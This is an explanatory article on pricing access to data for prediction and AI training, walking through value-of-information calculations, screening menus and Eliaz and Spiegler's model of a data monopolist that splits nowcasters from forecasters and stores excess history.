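# Selling access to data for prediction and AI training: how data is priced and what follows for data monopolies

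## What does a data seller sell, and what is it worth to a buyer?

A data seller owns a dataset and charges others for access to it. Buyers want to train a model, make a forecast, or make a decision that depends on facts they do not know. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) traces research on such sales back to 1986, when the economists Admati and Pfleiderer studied a monopolist who sells information to traders. The survey defines a data market broadly, as any mechanism through which buyers and sellers exchange datasets or things made from them, such as answers to queries and trained models.

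Much of the theory concerns a seller who is a monopolist, meaning nobody else sells a close substitute. Eliaz and Spiegler (2025), in *Monopolistic Data Dumping*, give two real cases that come close to monopoly. NielsenIQ sells access to exclusive data on consumers, and the picture agency Getty Images works with Defined.AI to build exclusive datasets for training image models.

### Who buys and who sells

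Model developers buy AI training data mostly from publishers, picture libraries and online platforms. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly disclosed deals. News accounted for 26 of them, images for 16, academic work for 15 and content written by platform users for 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, far ahead of Google with six. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) report in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that most such licences are non-exclusive, so the owner of an archive can license it to several developers at once. They also warn that most transactions stay private, so any public list is incomplete.

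Some developers took text from the open web without paying. Anthropic relied for years on fair use, the American copyright rule that permits some copying without a licence. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Associated Press had become the first news publisher it paid. Publishers are trying to agree on common licensing standards through a coalition that the New York Times has joined (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Training is also becoming a smaller part of what publishers license, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

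Forecasters, especially investors, are the other large group of customers. Investors buy raw data, partly processed data or finished signals, a division that Farboodi and Veldkamp (2022), in *Data and Markets*, take from an industry study. They call sources beyond company accounts and market prices "alternative data". In a survey reported in Neudata's *Alternative data budget confidence hits 3-year high while AI returns remain efficiency-led* (2026), 97% of buyers of such data expected their spending to rise or hold steady. New sources keep appearing, and Graham (2026), in *Is alt data betting on prediction markets?*, counts prediction market prices among the richest in years.

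All these users want to learn about a population, for example how a language works, how demand for a product changes, or what a typical household buys. Other data sellers sell facts about particular people. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) describes their two main products. One is a list of prospects, such as the people attending a party in a given town. The other is a "data append", which gives the buyer extra facts about customers it has already identified. For instance, the credit bureau Equifax monitors a borrower for new debts between the approval of a loan and its closing. Buyers use such data to target people or to set the prices they are offered, which raises questions about privacy and how those people will react. The same purchase records can be sold for both purposes, but the economics differ, and what follows concerns data about populations.

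### Costly to make, free to share, possible to withhold

Any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images at the same time without leaving less for the others, whereas a kilogram of rice that one person eats is gone for everyone else. Economists call goods like data nonrival, and *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) builds a theory of the data economy on this property. Another copy of the data also costs next to nothing. In the model in *Data and Inequality* (2026), a monopolist sells data to firms and can serve any number of them at zero cost.

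Producing the first copy of a dataset costs money, because someone has to gather, clean and store the data. Eliaz and Spiegler list the expenses of storing it: round-the-clock power and cooling, replacement hardware, backups and maintenance. In their model, these costs depend on how much data the seller holds, not on how many people use it.

A data seller can refuse access to anyone who has not paid, which makes data an excludable public good, like a pay-television channel. Street lighting has a similar cost structure, but nobody can charge passers-by for it. *Information Markets and Nonmarkets* (Bergemann and Ottaviani, 2021) sets out the trade-off this creates. Once the data exists, turning away a user who would gain even a little from it wastes that gain and saves nothing. But if everyone expects the data to be free, nobody has a commercial reason to collect it.

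How well an owner can exclude others depends on the data. Jones and Tonetti think large datasets are easier to guard than ideas, since an owner can encrypt data and monitor access, while engineers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Bergemann and Ottaviani are less confident and treat the difficulty of exclusion as a basic feature of information. A retailer keeps its sales records on its own servers, but a newspaper puts its articles on public pages, where they can be scraped. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal 2026) reports an estimate that brokers have built a $1 billion business on reselling scraped content. Models of a data monopolist assume that exclusion works, so they fit the retailer better than the newspaper.

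Trust is also a problem, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. A buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, but may have no need to pay after seeing it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that this problem is worse for data than for other goods, because a buyer who inspects a dataset may be able to keep a perfect copy.

### Willingness to pay as a better decision

Data has value to a firm only if it helps the firm make better decisions. The firm's willingness to pay is therefore the difference between the payoff it expects from its best decision with the data and from its best decision without it. In *Data and Inequality*, this is the difference in expected profit between an informed firm and an uninformed one. The firm has to rely on expected payoffs because it pays before it learns what the data shows.

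In a standard example, a user wants to estimate one number, such as the average demand for a product. Before buying any data, the user believes the number is normally distributed with variance 2. Each observation equals the true number plus independent noise with variance 1. The user chooses an estimate and loses one dollar for each unit of squared error.

Without data, the best estimate is the mean of the user's beliefs, and the expected squared error is then the variance, 2. Observations shrink that variance. The easiest way to see by how much is to work with precision, which is one divided by the variance, because precisions of independent normal signals simply add up. The user starts with a precision of 1/2, and each observation adds 1. After n observations the precision is n + 1/2, so the remaining variance is 2/(2n + 1). The value of the data is the drop in variance:

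value of n observations = 2 − 2/(2n + 1) = 4n/(2n + 1)

| Observations | Remaining variance | Value | Added by the last observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.78 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.0001 |

The first observation removes two thirds of the loss that any amount of data could remove here. No quantity of data is worth more than 2, because the user loses only 2 through ignorance. This maximum is lower if the observations share an error that averaging cannot remove, as they would if they all came from the same unusual month.

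The remaining variance depends on the number of observations, not their values. So a user who can trust the seller about a sample's size and quality can work out what it is worth before seeing it, and Arrow's problem disappears. Such trust is a generous assumption for real data markets.

The ceiling applies to one decision. A firm that uses the same estimate for a thousand such decisions saves a thousand times as much, so it would pay up to $1,333 for the first observation. Farboodi and Veldkamp make the same point about large firms, which can use one dataset for more customers and products.

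Real data mostly show diminishing returns of this kind, though they don't always fit the formula. In Bergemann and Ottaviani's review, two studies found that more data on a person improves predictions about that person at a diminishing rate. Results conflict for data pooled across users. One study found substantial but diminishing returns, and another found no improvement in average accuracy. A study of Amazon's sales forecasts also found diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti report that in this study, forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, while adding more products to a category hardly helped. Experiments that test new ideas can be an exception, because further trials may keep their value for a long time if a few ideas are worth enormously more than the rest.

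Diminishing returns and nonrivalry determine how much data is worth keeping. Suppose storing each observation costs 10 cents. For a single user, the third observation adds 11 cents of value and the fourth only 6, so it pays to keep only three. If a hundred identical users share the same database, each observation is worth a hundred times as much in total but still costs 10 cents to store. It then pays to keep 31, only about ten times as many as for a single user.

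### Experiments, and when one is more informative than another

A data seller may offer a sample of numbers, a yes-or-no report, a ranking or a deliberately blurred version of its records. Economists model all of these as experiments, a concept from the statistician David Blackwell. An experiment specifies, for each possible state of the world, the probability of each signal the buyer may receive. When the product is a sample, the state is the true average and the signal is the observations.

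Bergemann and Ottaviani write the value of an experiment as follows. Let θᵢ be the probability that the buyer gives to state i, πᵢₖ the probability of signal k in that state, and u(i, a) the payoff from action a in it. Then

value = Σₖ maxₐ Σᵢ θᵢ πᵢₖ u(i, a) − maxₐ Σᵢ θᵢ u(i, a)

The buyer picks the best action for each signal in the first term, but must pick one action for all cases in the second.

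A firm is deciding whether to launch a product. Launching earns 10 if demand is strong and loses 10 if it is weak, while staying out earns nothing. The firm thinks strong demand is 60% likely, so without data it launches and expects 6 − 4 = 2. A seller offers a report that is right 80% of the time, whether demand is strong or weak. The firm launches after a favourable report, which contributes 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4 to its expected payoff, and stays out after an unfavourable one. The report raises the expected payoff from 2 to 4, so it is worth 2. The same report is worth nothing to a firm that thinks strong demand is 90% likely, because strong demand would still be more likely than weak demand after an unfavourable report, and the firm would launch anyway.

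One experiment is more informative than another if a user could produce the second from the first by adding noise. For example, if a report is right 90% of the time and a user flips its verdict at random one time in eight, the result is right 80% of the time, so the 90% report is more informative than the 80% one. A sample of four is also more informative than a sample of one from the same source, since the user can throw three observations away. Blackwell proved that one experiment is more informative than another in this sense exactly when every user, with any beliefs and facing any decision, finds it at least as valuable.

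Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. Suppose one report is always favourable when demand is strong and favourable half the time when demand is weak. Another is favourable half the time when demand is strong and never favourable when demand is weak. The table gives the value of four reports to three firms that differ only in how likely they think strong demand is.

| Report | 40% likely | 60% likely | 90% likely |
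| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Right 80% of the time | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Never misses strong demand | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Never misses weak demand | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two firms deciding whether to launch the same product disagree about which report is better because they lean different ways. The firm that leans towards launching would change its mind only on bad news, so it prefers the report whose bad news is certain. The other firm leans against launching, so it prefers the report whose good news is certain.

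### Hidden types and menus

A seller that knew what each user would gain could simply sell all the data to every user, since serving another user costs nothing, and charge each one exactly what it is willing to pay. The seller usually does not know this. Users differ in type, for example in what they want to predict or which data they already have, and a user has no reason to disclose its type truthfully if doing so raises the price.

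Sellers of ordinary goods have the same difficulty, and a café shows how they deal with it. Half the customers are light drinkers, who would pay $3 for a small coffee and $4 for a large one. The other half are heavy drinkers, who would pay $4 for a small and $7 for a large. If coffee cost nothing to make and the café could tell the two groups apart, it would sell everyone a large cup, charging light drinkers $4 and heavy drinkers $7. It would then take $11 from every two customers, one of each kind.

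A café that cannot tell light drinkers from heavy drinkers could sell only large cups. At $4 a cup it earns $8 from each pair, and at $7 it earns $7, because the light drinker leaves. It earns more by offering a small cup for $3 and a large one for $6. The light drinker buys the small cup and gains nothing. The heavy drinker values the small cup at $4, so would gain $1 from either size and is just willing to buy the large one. The café now earns $9 per pair.

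This menu must satisfy two conditions. Under the participation constraint, each customer must do at least as well by buying as by leaving. Under the incentive constraint, no customer may prefer the cup meant for the other type. If V is a type's willingness to pay and p is the price, the participation constraint is V(own cup) − p(own cup) ≥ 0, and the incentive constraint is V(own cup) − p(own cup) ≥ V(other cup) − p(other cup). The dollar that the heavy drinker keeps is called an information rent, and the café has to give it up because it cannot tell the types apart. Designing a menu so that different types choose different items is called screening, and it allows price discrimination without anyone having to reveal a type.

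Screening is socially wasteful. Light drinkers value a large cup at $1 more than a small one, and the larger cup costs the café nothing extra to pour, but the café doesn't offer it to them at $4 because heavy drinkers would then buy it instead of paying $6. The menu is most profitable only when between a third and three quarters of customers are heavy drinkers. Below that range, the café earns more by selling everyone a large cup for $4. Above it, the café earns more by selling only large cups at $7 and losing the light drinkers.

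Data suits this kind of pricing because a seller can create a lesser version at almost no cost by withholding some records, delaying delivery or adding noise. Bergemann and Ottaviani compare this to selling deliberately "damaged goods". They add that data sellers can degrade their product in more ways than other sellers can, because users care about different parts of the data.

### Why users of data are harder to sort

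In the café, the heavy drinker values any cup more than the light drinker does, and would also pay more to go from a small cup to a large one ($3 against $1). This is the single-crossing property, which means that the user who values the product more also values each extra unit more. It simplifies the café's task, because the heavy drinker would miss any coffee removed from the small cup more than the light drinker would. Shrinking the small cup therefore always makes it easier to charge the heavy drinker more for the large one.

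Some users of data can be ranked by how much they value it, with one valuing every observation more than another does. For example, if one firm makes a thousand decisions with an estimate and another makes ten, the first values every observation a hundred times as much. But users who hold different data, or who want to learn different things, often can't be ranked this way.

*Selling supplemental information* (2025) shows that a buyer who would pay more than another for a full dataset may pay less for part of it. Its example concerns data used to set prices for consumers, but the pattern is general. A concert promoter sells tickets to students, who would pay $50, and professionals, who would pay $100 and make up 70% of the audience. A single price of $100 earns an average of $70 per head and separate prices earn $85, so data that identifies which group each person belongs to is worth $15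 per head. Data on civil status alone is worth nothing to this promoter. A second promoter already knows who lives in a house and who lives in a flat, and adding civil status is enough to identify everyone's group. This promoter would therefore pay $11.60 per head for civil status and the same for the full data.

The same thing happens with data about populations. In a variant of their model, Eliaz and Spiegler consider data users who serve different mixes of two groups, such as young and old customers. Suppose one firm's customers are 90% young and another's are half young and half old. A database holds four observations on each group, the prior variance of each group's average is 1, and the noise variance is 1. The four observations on a group are then worth 0.8 times the square of that group's share of the firm's customers.

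| Data | Firm with 90% young customers | Firm with 50% young customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the young | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| On the old | 0.008 | 0.200 |
| Both | 0.656 | 0.400 |

The specialised firm would pay more than the balanced firm for the whole database but almost nothing for the data on the old alone, so it matters a great deal which data the seller leaves out of a cheaper plan. If the seller sells both firms everything at 0.40, the specialised firm keeps a rent of 0.256. If it instead offers the balanced firm a plan without the data on the old at 0.20, the specialised firm would take that plan too, and its rent would rise to 0.448. The specialised firm has no use for a plan without the data on the young, so by offering that one the seller can charge the specialised firm the full 0.656 that the whole database is worth to it and still collect 0.20 from the balanced firm.

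Eliaz and Spiegler's main model relies on a similar reversal over time. Nowcasters, who want the current value of a quantity, pay more for any database that contains current data than forecasters, who want the quantity's long-run value. But nowcasters gain less than forecasters from each additional old observation.

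## How does a monopolist set fees and access for users who predict different things?

Eliaz and Spiegler's model has one seller, one database and two types of user who want to learn different things from the data. For example, average household spending on groceries has a long-run level, but a heatwave or a strike can push spending above or below that level in any one quarter. A supermarket placing next week's orders wants to know what households spend now, so it is a nowcaster. A company deciding whether to build a warehouse wants to know the long-run level, so it is a forecaster. The seller can't tell the two apart if it doesn't know what a customer will do with the data.

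The database covers two periods, one past and one current. Each observation is the sum of three independent parts:

observation = long-run value + shock of its period + its own noise

Observations from the same period share a shock, but each has its own noise. The forecaster wants to know the long-run value, and the nowcaster wants to know the long-run value plus the current shock. Let σ² be the variance of the long-run value, and let each shock and noise term have variance 1. The database holds n₀ historical observations and n₁ current ones. The seller already has this data and chooses only who gets access and at what price.

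As in the earlier example of average demand, a user loses one dollar for each unit of squared error. Data is therefore worth one dollar to the user for each unit by which it reduces the variance of what they want to predict.

### What the data is worth to each type

For a forecaster, the shocks are errors. The average of n observations from one period misses the long-run value by the shock, which has variance 1, plus the averaged noise, which has variance 1/n. The total variance is (n + 1)/n, so the precision is n/(n + 1). The shocks of the two periods are independent, so their precisions add up, and the forecaster's willingness to pay is

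V_F = σ² − 1 / (1/σ² + n₀/(n₀ + 1) + n₁/(n₁ + 1))

Observations from one period can add at most 1 to the forecaster's precision, no matter how many there are, because averaging removes the noise but leaves the shock. If σ² is 2, an unlimited number of historical observations is worth 1.33 to a forecaster, which is no more than a single observation from each period is worth.

The nowcaster's value takes two steps. Historical data first reduces the variance of the long-run value from σ² to

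v = 1 / (1/σ² + n₀/(n₀ + 1))

The current value then has variance v + 1, because the current shock is still unknown. Each current observation measures the current value directly and adds 1 to its precision. Before buying anything the nowcaster faced a variance of σ² + 1, so its willingness to pay is

V_N = σ² + 1 − 1 / (1/(v + 1) + n₁)

The table applies both formulas to a database with one observation from each period, again with σ² = 2.

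| Data | Forecaster | Nowcaster | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Current only | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 |

Historical data alone is worth the same to both types, because it helps both learn the long-run value and contains no information about the current shock. Any sample that includes current data is worth more to the nowcaster, because the shock in that data is part of what the nowcaster wants to measure but is noise to the forecaster.

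The gap between the types widens from 0 to 1 when current data is added to historical data, but narrows from 1.25 to 1 when historical data is added to current data. A nowcaster with current data gains only 0.08 from historical data, because it already has a direct measurement of its target. The forecaster gains 0.33, because only a second period with a different shock can help it separate the long-run value from the current shock. In general, if there are n₁ current observations, an extra historical observation is worth (n₁ + 1)² times as much to the forecaster as to the nowcaster. That is four times as much here, and would be a hundred times as much with nine current observations.

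For current data the ratio runs the other way, and it is simplest to see in the example. After one historical observation, the remaining variance of the long-run value is 1, the same as the variance of the current shock. If current spending turns out to be higher than expected, half of the surprise is therefore probably long-run and half temporary. The forecaster moves its estimate half as far as the nowcaster does. Squared error turns that half into a quarter, so any amount of current data is worth a quarter as much to the forecaster (0.33) as to the nowcaster (1.33). In general the fraction is

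f = (v / (v + 1))²

It depends on the historical data but not on how much current data the user has already seen.

### Deriving the menu

Let λ be the share of nowcasters among users. The seller designs one plan for forecasters and one for nowcasters, and the two may be identical. Each plan sets a fee and the number of observations of each kind that the user may see.

The menu has to satisfy four constraints, a participation constraint and an incentive constraint for each type, but only two of them hold the fees down. One is the forecasters' participation constraint. If forecasters strictly preferred buying to leaving, the seller could raise both fees by the same small amount without losing anyone. The other is the nowcasters' incentive constraint. If nowcasters strictly preferred their own plan to the forecasters' plan, the seller could raise the nowcasters' fee alone. Nowcasters never value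 the forecasters' plan less than forecasters do, so they are always willing to buy something. The fees are then

forecasters' fee = V_F(forecasters' plan)

nowcasters' fee = V_N(nowcasters' plan) − [V_N(forecasters' plan) − V_F(forecasters' plan)]

The term in square brackets is the nowcasters' information rent, which is the difference between how much nowcasters and forecasters value the forecasters' plan. The seller therefore wants to offer forecasters a plan that is valuable to them but keeps this difference small.

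The seller gives nowcasters the whole database because more access raises what they will pay without tempting other users to choose the same package. It gives forecasters all the historical data because this raises their fee and narrows the gap, which lets the seller charge nowcasters more as well.

Current data involves a trade-off. Suppose the seller adds some to the forecasters' plan, enough to be worth $1 to a nowcaster and therefore f dollars to a forecaster. The forecasters' fee rises by f. The nowcasters' fee falls by 1 − f, because the cheaper plan has become more tempting. Average revenue per user changes by

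(1 − λ)f − λ(1 − f) = f − λ

If the share of nowcasters is below f, the seller gains from each bit of current data it adds to the forecasters' plan, so it includes all of it. If the share is above f, each addition loses money, so the seller includes none. Eliaz and Spiegler call this a "bang-bang" solution. It arises because f doesn't depend on how much current data the plan already contains. If f fell as current data was added, the seller might include only some of it.

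Forecasters don't want the nowcasters' plan, because it costs at least as much as the whole database is worth to them.

### Fees in the example

With one observation from each period and σ² = 2, f is 1/4, so the seller's choice depends on whether more than 25% of users are nowcasters. Below that threshold, the seller offers a single plan with all the data for 1.33, the most that forecasters will pay. Nowcasters value that plan at 2.33, so they keep a rent of 1. Above the threshold, the seller offers history alone for 1 and all the data for 2.33, much as exchanges sell delayed prices for less than live ones.

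Under the split menu, no user keeps any surplus. Forecasters pay 1 and nowcasters pay 2.33, which is exactly what the data is worth to each group. Switching to the cheaper plan would not give nowcasters a surplus, because they would pay 1 for history that is worth only 1 to them. In the café, by contrast, heavy drinkers kept a dollar of surplus because they valued the small cup more than light drinkers did.

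The table compares average revenue per user under four policies. Under the second, the forecasters' plan includes the current observation with noise of variance 2 instead of 1, which makes it half as informative as an ordinary observation. Forecasters pay 1.25 for this plan, and nowcasters pay 1.58 for full access.

| Policy | 10% nowcasters | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything for 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
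| Blurred current data for forecasters | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| History for 1, everything for 2.33 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| Everything for 2.33, nothing cheaper | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1.17 | 2.10 |

At 25% the first three policies earn the same. With 100 users, the split menu collects 75 from the forecasters and 58.33 from the nowcasters, for a total of 133.33. The single plan collects the same total by charging each user about 1.33. Above or below the 25% threshold, one of the extremes earns more than the blurred version.

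The option in the last row is never the most profitable. The café stopped selling its small cup once heavy drinkers made up more than three quarters of the customers, because offering the small cup meant selling the large one at a discount. The history-only plan requires no such discount, so the seller keeps offering it even if forecasters are very rare.

The seller would earn less if it withheld the wrong data. If the cheap plan offered current data without history, forecasters would still pay 1 for it. But nowcasters value current data alone at 2.25, so they would gain 1.25 by taking the cheap plan, and the seller could charge them no more than 1.08 for the whole database. It would earn more by selling the whole database to everyone for 1.33.

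When the share of nowcasters crosses the 25% threshold, the seller's revenue hardly changes but users lose a lot. Just below it, each nowcaster keeps a surplus of 1, an average of 0.25 over all users. Just above it, nowcasters pay 1 more for the same data and keep no surplus. The seller gains almost nothing overall because the other three quarters of users no longer see current data, which was worth 0.33 to each of them and would have cost nothing to provide. A ban on tiered access might restore that value, but a seller limited to one plan could instead price forecasters out.

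### What moves the threshold

Since the threshold equals f, it depends on two things, the variance of the long-run value and the amount of historical data.

| Variance of the long-run value | No history | 1 historical observation | 4 | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 83% | 39% | 28% | 23% |

The threshold is low when the long-run value varies little compared with the shocks. Current data then mostly reflects the shock, so forecasters would pay little for it and the seller loses little by withholding it from them. More historical data also lowers the threshold, because forecasters who already know the long-run value fairly well learn less from current data. A seller with a long archive is therefore more likely to split its users than one with a short archive and the same customers.

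With no history, the split menu leaves forecasters with nothing to buy. The amount of current data affects the fees but not the threshold. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the threshold always lies between (σ²/(1 + 2σ²))², its value with unlimited history, and (σ²/(1 + σ²))², its value with none. So however much data it has, the seller splits its users if enough of them are nowcasters and doesn't if almost none are.

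### Narrow and broad training data

Eliaz and Spiegler also interpret the current sample as data from a narrow domain and the historical sample as data from a broad one. The same algebra applies because it doesn't require the two samples to come from different times. Suppose a publisher holds an archive of tax rulings and an archive of general legal writing. The features common to all legal writing correspond to the long-run value, and those peculiar to tax law correspond to the current shock. A developer building a tax assistant is then the nowcaster, and a developer building a general legal model is the forecaster.

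On this reading, the publisher sells the general archive to both and charges extra for the tax rulings. If enough of the publisher's customers are specialists, the general developer trains without the rulings, even though they would have improved its model and supplying them would have cost no one anything. The analogy is loose, since training a model involves far more than estimating one number, but it gives a reason to sell specialised data separately that is unrelated to the cost of collecting it.

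The model also implies that the general developer pays less than the specialist, which is hard to reconcile with the deals that Jia and colleagues collected, where OpenAI was the most frequent buyer. It assumes that both types lose a dollar per unit of squared error, but a company that will serve a general model to hundreds of millions of people has far more to lose from errors than a firm with a few thousand tax lawyers as customers.

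The seller's best plans depend on how much errors cost each group. Suppose an error costs forecasters twice as much as nowcasters. Forecasters now value history alone at 2, current data alone at 2 and both together at 2.67, while nowcasters' values stay at 1, 2.25 and 2.33. Because forecasters would now pay more for the whole database, the seller gives them full access for 2.67 and restricts nowcasters' access to history instead. As long as nowcasters make up less than seven eighths of users, the seller's best plan for them contains the current observation and a heavily blurred historical one, equivalent to a fifth of an ordinary observation, for 2.29. With that much history in the nowcasters' plan, forecasters are indifferent between the two plans.

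So once the forecasters' stakes are high enough, the menu differs from the original in two ways. Not everyone gets all the history, and access to the rest of the data is no longer all or nothing. The seller still restricts the data that matters more to the higher-paying type than to the other. Here that is history, whose loss would reduce the data's value by 0.67 for these forecasters and by only 0.08 for nowcasters. In a market where general-purpose developers pay the most, the seller would restrict the broad data, and specialists would go without it.

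### Two types in general

Nima Haghpanah and Ron Siegel solve the two-type problem for any set of products in *Screening Two Types*. They assume that each user's payoff is its valuation minus the fee, and they impose no single-crossing condition. A type's efficient option is the one that creates the most value net of cost when that type uses it. A type is "uncontested" if it would pay more for its efficient option than the other type would. In the most profitable menu, an uncontested type gets its efficient option and the other type keeps no surplus.

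Once a database exists, giving everyone full access is efficient, so the uncontested type is the one that would pay more for the whole database. In the original example this is the nowcaster, who would pay 2.33, while the forecaster would pay 1.33. When the forecaster's stakes are doubled, it is the forecaster, who would pay 2.67, while the nowcaster would still pay 2.33. Comparing these two amounts is enough to tell which type gets the whole database and which is left with no surplus.

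Haghpanah and Siegel also characterise what the other type gets, but Eliaz and Spiegler found it simpler to derive the forecasters' plan directly from the value formulas than to adapt that more general result. The general theory also takes the available products as given, so it can't be used to determine which data a seller would store.

### More than two types

Real users come in more than two types, and *Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) allows any number of them, as long as they can be ranked so that a higher type values every product more. Suppose a product has two features, and more of the first brings the types' valuations proportionally closer together while more of the second drives them apart. The seller should then give everyone the maximum of the first feature and use only the second for screening. Adding history to current data lowers the ratio of the nowcaster's value to the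 forecaster's from 2.25 to 1.75, while adding current data to history raises it from 1 to 1.75. By this test, too, everyone should get the history and only current data should vary between plans. The shares of the different types affect the prices but not which feature should vary.

A third type of user, between the other two, wants to predict a near future in which half the current shock will have faded. History is worth 1 to this user, as it is to everyone, and the whole database is worth 1.75. Adding current data to a plan is worth 0.33 to forecasters, 0.75 to the middle type and 1.33 to nowcasters. If the three types are equally common, the seller earns most by charging 0.75 for the addition, because two thirds of users buy it. The seller therefore offers history for 1 and the whole database for 1.75.

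Even with three types, access to current data is still all or nothing. Blurring the data or withholding part of it reduces its value to all three types by the same percentage, and Yang recalls that a single posted price is best when lesser versions only reduce value in this way. However, nowcasters now keep a surplus of 0.58, because they pay 1.75 for data worth 2.33 to them. The result that a split menu leaves users with no surplus is therefore specific to the two-type case.

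Fees and access are harder to set when users can't be ranked in this way. Among the firms with different mixes of young and old customers, a cheap plan without the data on the young did not tempt the firm that specialised in the young. That approach fails once there is a firm that specialises in the old, because that firm would take the cheap plan. Eliaz and Spiegler solve a symmetric version with four types of firm, two specialised and two more balanced. In each pair, one firm serves mostly the young and the other mostly the old. Suppose the split is 90–10 for the specialised firms and 60–40 for the balanced ones. With four observations on each group, the whole database is worth 0.656 to a specialised firm and 0.416 to a balanced one.

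The seller then sells the whole database either to everyone for 0.416 or only to the specialised firms for 0.656. It sells only to the specialised firms when they exceed 63% of users. Any partial plan worth selling to balanced firms would appeal too strongly to one of the specialised groups. The waste is larger here than with nowcasters and forecasters because the excluded users lose the whole database rather than part of it.

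Other sellers of digital goods offer far more than two plans. One reason, according to *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026), is that the most profitable menus are typically large when an extra option costs the seller little to add. Its examples include cloud computing, where a provider can vary the processors, memory and storage of each machine it rents out. A data seller can vary its product in at least as many ways. The two-plan menu is a much better guide to which data a seller restricts than to how many plans it will offer.

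### Other losses, sellers and rivals

All-or-nothing access to current data depends on the assumption that users' losses grow with the square of their error. Suppose instead that users lose a dollar for each unit of absolute error, so that a miss of 2 loses them twice as much as a miss of 1, rather than four times as much. History alone is then worth 0.33 to a forecaster but only 0.25 to a nowcaster, who still faces the whole current shock and gains less from removing a little uncertainty. Because nowcasters would now strictly refuse to pay 0.33 for history alone, the seller can add about an eighth of a current observation to the forecasters' plan, raise its price to 0.37 and still charge nowcasters the full 0.73 that the whole database is worth to them. Withholding all current data is therefore never the best policy in this version, though the seller still has a reason to ration it.

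The assumption of a single seller matters more for the fees than for the split. If someone else gave away the same historical data, the monopolist could no longer charge for it and would lose 1 per user. It could still sell current data, which is worth 0.33 to forecasters and 1.33 to nowcasters, so it would still exclude forecasters when nowcasters make up more than 25% of users. Competition over the current data, however, would undermine the high price that makes exclusion profitable. *Open Data and Financial Market Quality* (Cong, Li and Zheng, 2025) models financial markets and finds that competition among data vendors widens access to information about what assets are worth, but also encourages vendors to spread data on other traders' orders, which makes markets less liquid.

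Finally, the model assumes that each user's willingness to pay does not depend on who else buys. This assumption fits a supermarket and a warehouse company better than two hedge funds trading the same shares. In *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, Liu, Ma and Veldkamp treat data as a strategic substitute, meaning that it is worth less to a buyer when more of its competitors have it, and argue that this weakens a seller who cannot commit to limiting later sales. If forecasters and nowcasters competed with each other, withholding current data from forecasters would also make it more valuable to nowcasters, so the seller would have a reason to split its users even below the 25% threshold.

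## Which data does a monopolist collect and keep?

A data seller also decides what goes into its database, knowing how it will later sell access. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the seller could keep practically unlimited records from the past and present. It pays a constant cost c for each unit of data it stores, however many users see it, and deletes the rest, a practice they call data dumping. The quality of each record is fixed, so the model does not cover how selling by subscription affects investment in quality.

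The first-best database maximizes the total benefit to users minus the cost of storage. The monopolist chooses the second-best database when it can't observe users' types. If it could observe them, it would choose the first-best database, because it would charge every user their full willingness to pay and so collect the entire surplus. The two databases therefore differ because types are hidden, and market power alone would not make them differ.

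With n₀ units of history, n₁ units of current data and a share λ of nowcasters, the first-best database maximizes

λV_N(n₀, n₁) + (1 − λ)V_F(n₀, n₁) − c(n₀ + n₁)

A monopolist that withholds current data from forecasters collects everything its users gain, but forecasters gain only from history. It maximizes

λV_N(n₀, n₁) + (1 − λ)V_F(n₀, 0) − c(n₀ + n₁)

The only change is the zero, and all the results for a seller that splits its users follow from it.

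### The first-best database

Define a unit of data as enough records that their average has a noise variance of 1. If a single record has a noise variance of 1,000, a unit is 1,000 records, so it is possible to store a fraction of a unit. Suppose the variance of the long-run value is 2, half the users are nowcasters, and storing a unit costs $0.10 per user, or $10 for 100 users.

The first-best database has 0.540 units of history and 2.082 units of current data. These figures come from solving Eliaz and Spiegler's equations, since they don't report the databases for this case. At these amounts, the value of a little more of either kind of data, averaged over users, equals its cost. The table gives these marginal values in dollars per unit.

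| | Forecaster | Nowcaster | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More history | 0.181 | 0.019 | 0.100 |
| More current data | 0.045 | 0.155 | 0.100 |

The first-best database contains more current data than history, unless it contains no history. A given amount of data is equally useful to forecasters whichever period it comes from, because each period has its own shock and the two shocks are equally large, but nowcasters prefer current data. If a database held more history than current data, swapping the two amounts would therefore help nowcasters without hurting forecasters, at no extra cost.

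### Why the monopolist keeps too much history

When the variance is 2, the monopolist withholds current data from forecasters if the share of nowcasters is above a threshold. That threshold depends on what it has stored but never exceeds 44%, so it always withholds the data when half the users are nowcasters. Suppose it starts from the first-best database. Only nowcasters benefit from current data, so the average value of another unit across all users falls from 10 cents to just under 8, which is below its cost. Forecasters must learn about the long-run value from history alone, so another unit of history is worth 58 cents to them instead of 18. Its average value across all users triples to 30 cents. The monopolist therefore deletes some current data and stores more history.

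The monopolist stops cutting current data when the value of additional data to nowcasters again covers its cost, c per unit. Each unit adds 1 to a nowcaster's precision, so a small increase is worth, per unit, the square of the nowcaster's remaining variance. The monopolist therefore stores current data until λ × (remaining variance)² = c. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the remaining variance is √(0.1/0.5), or about 0.447.

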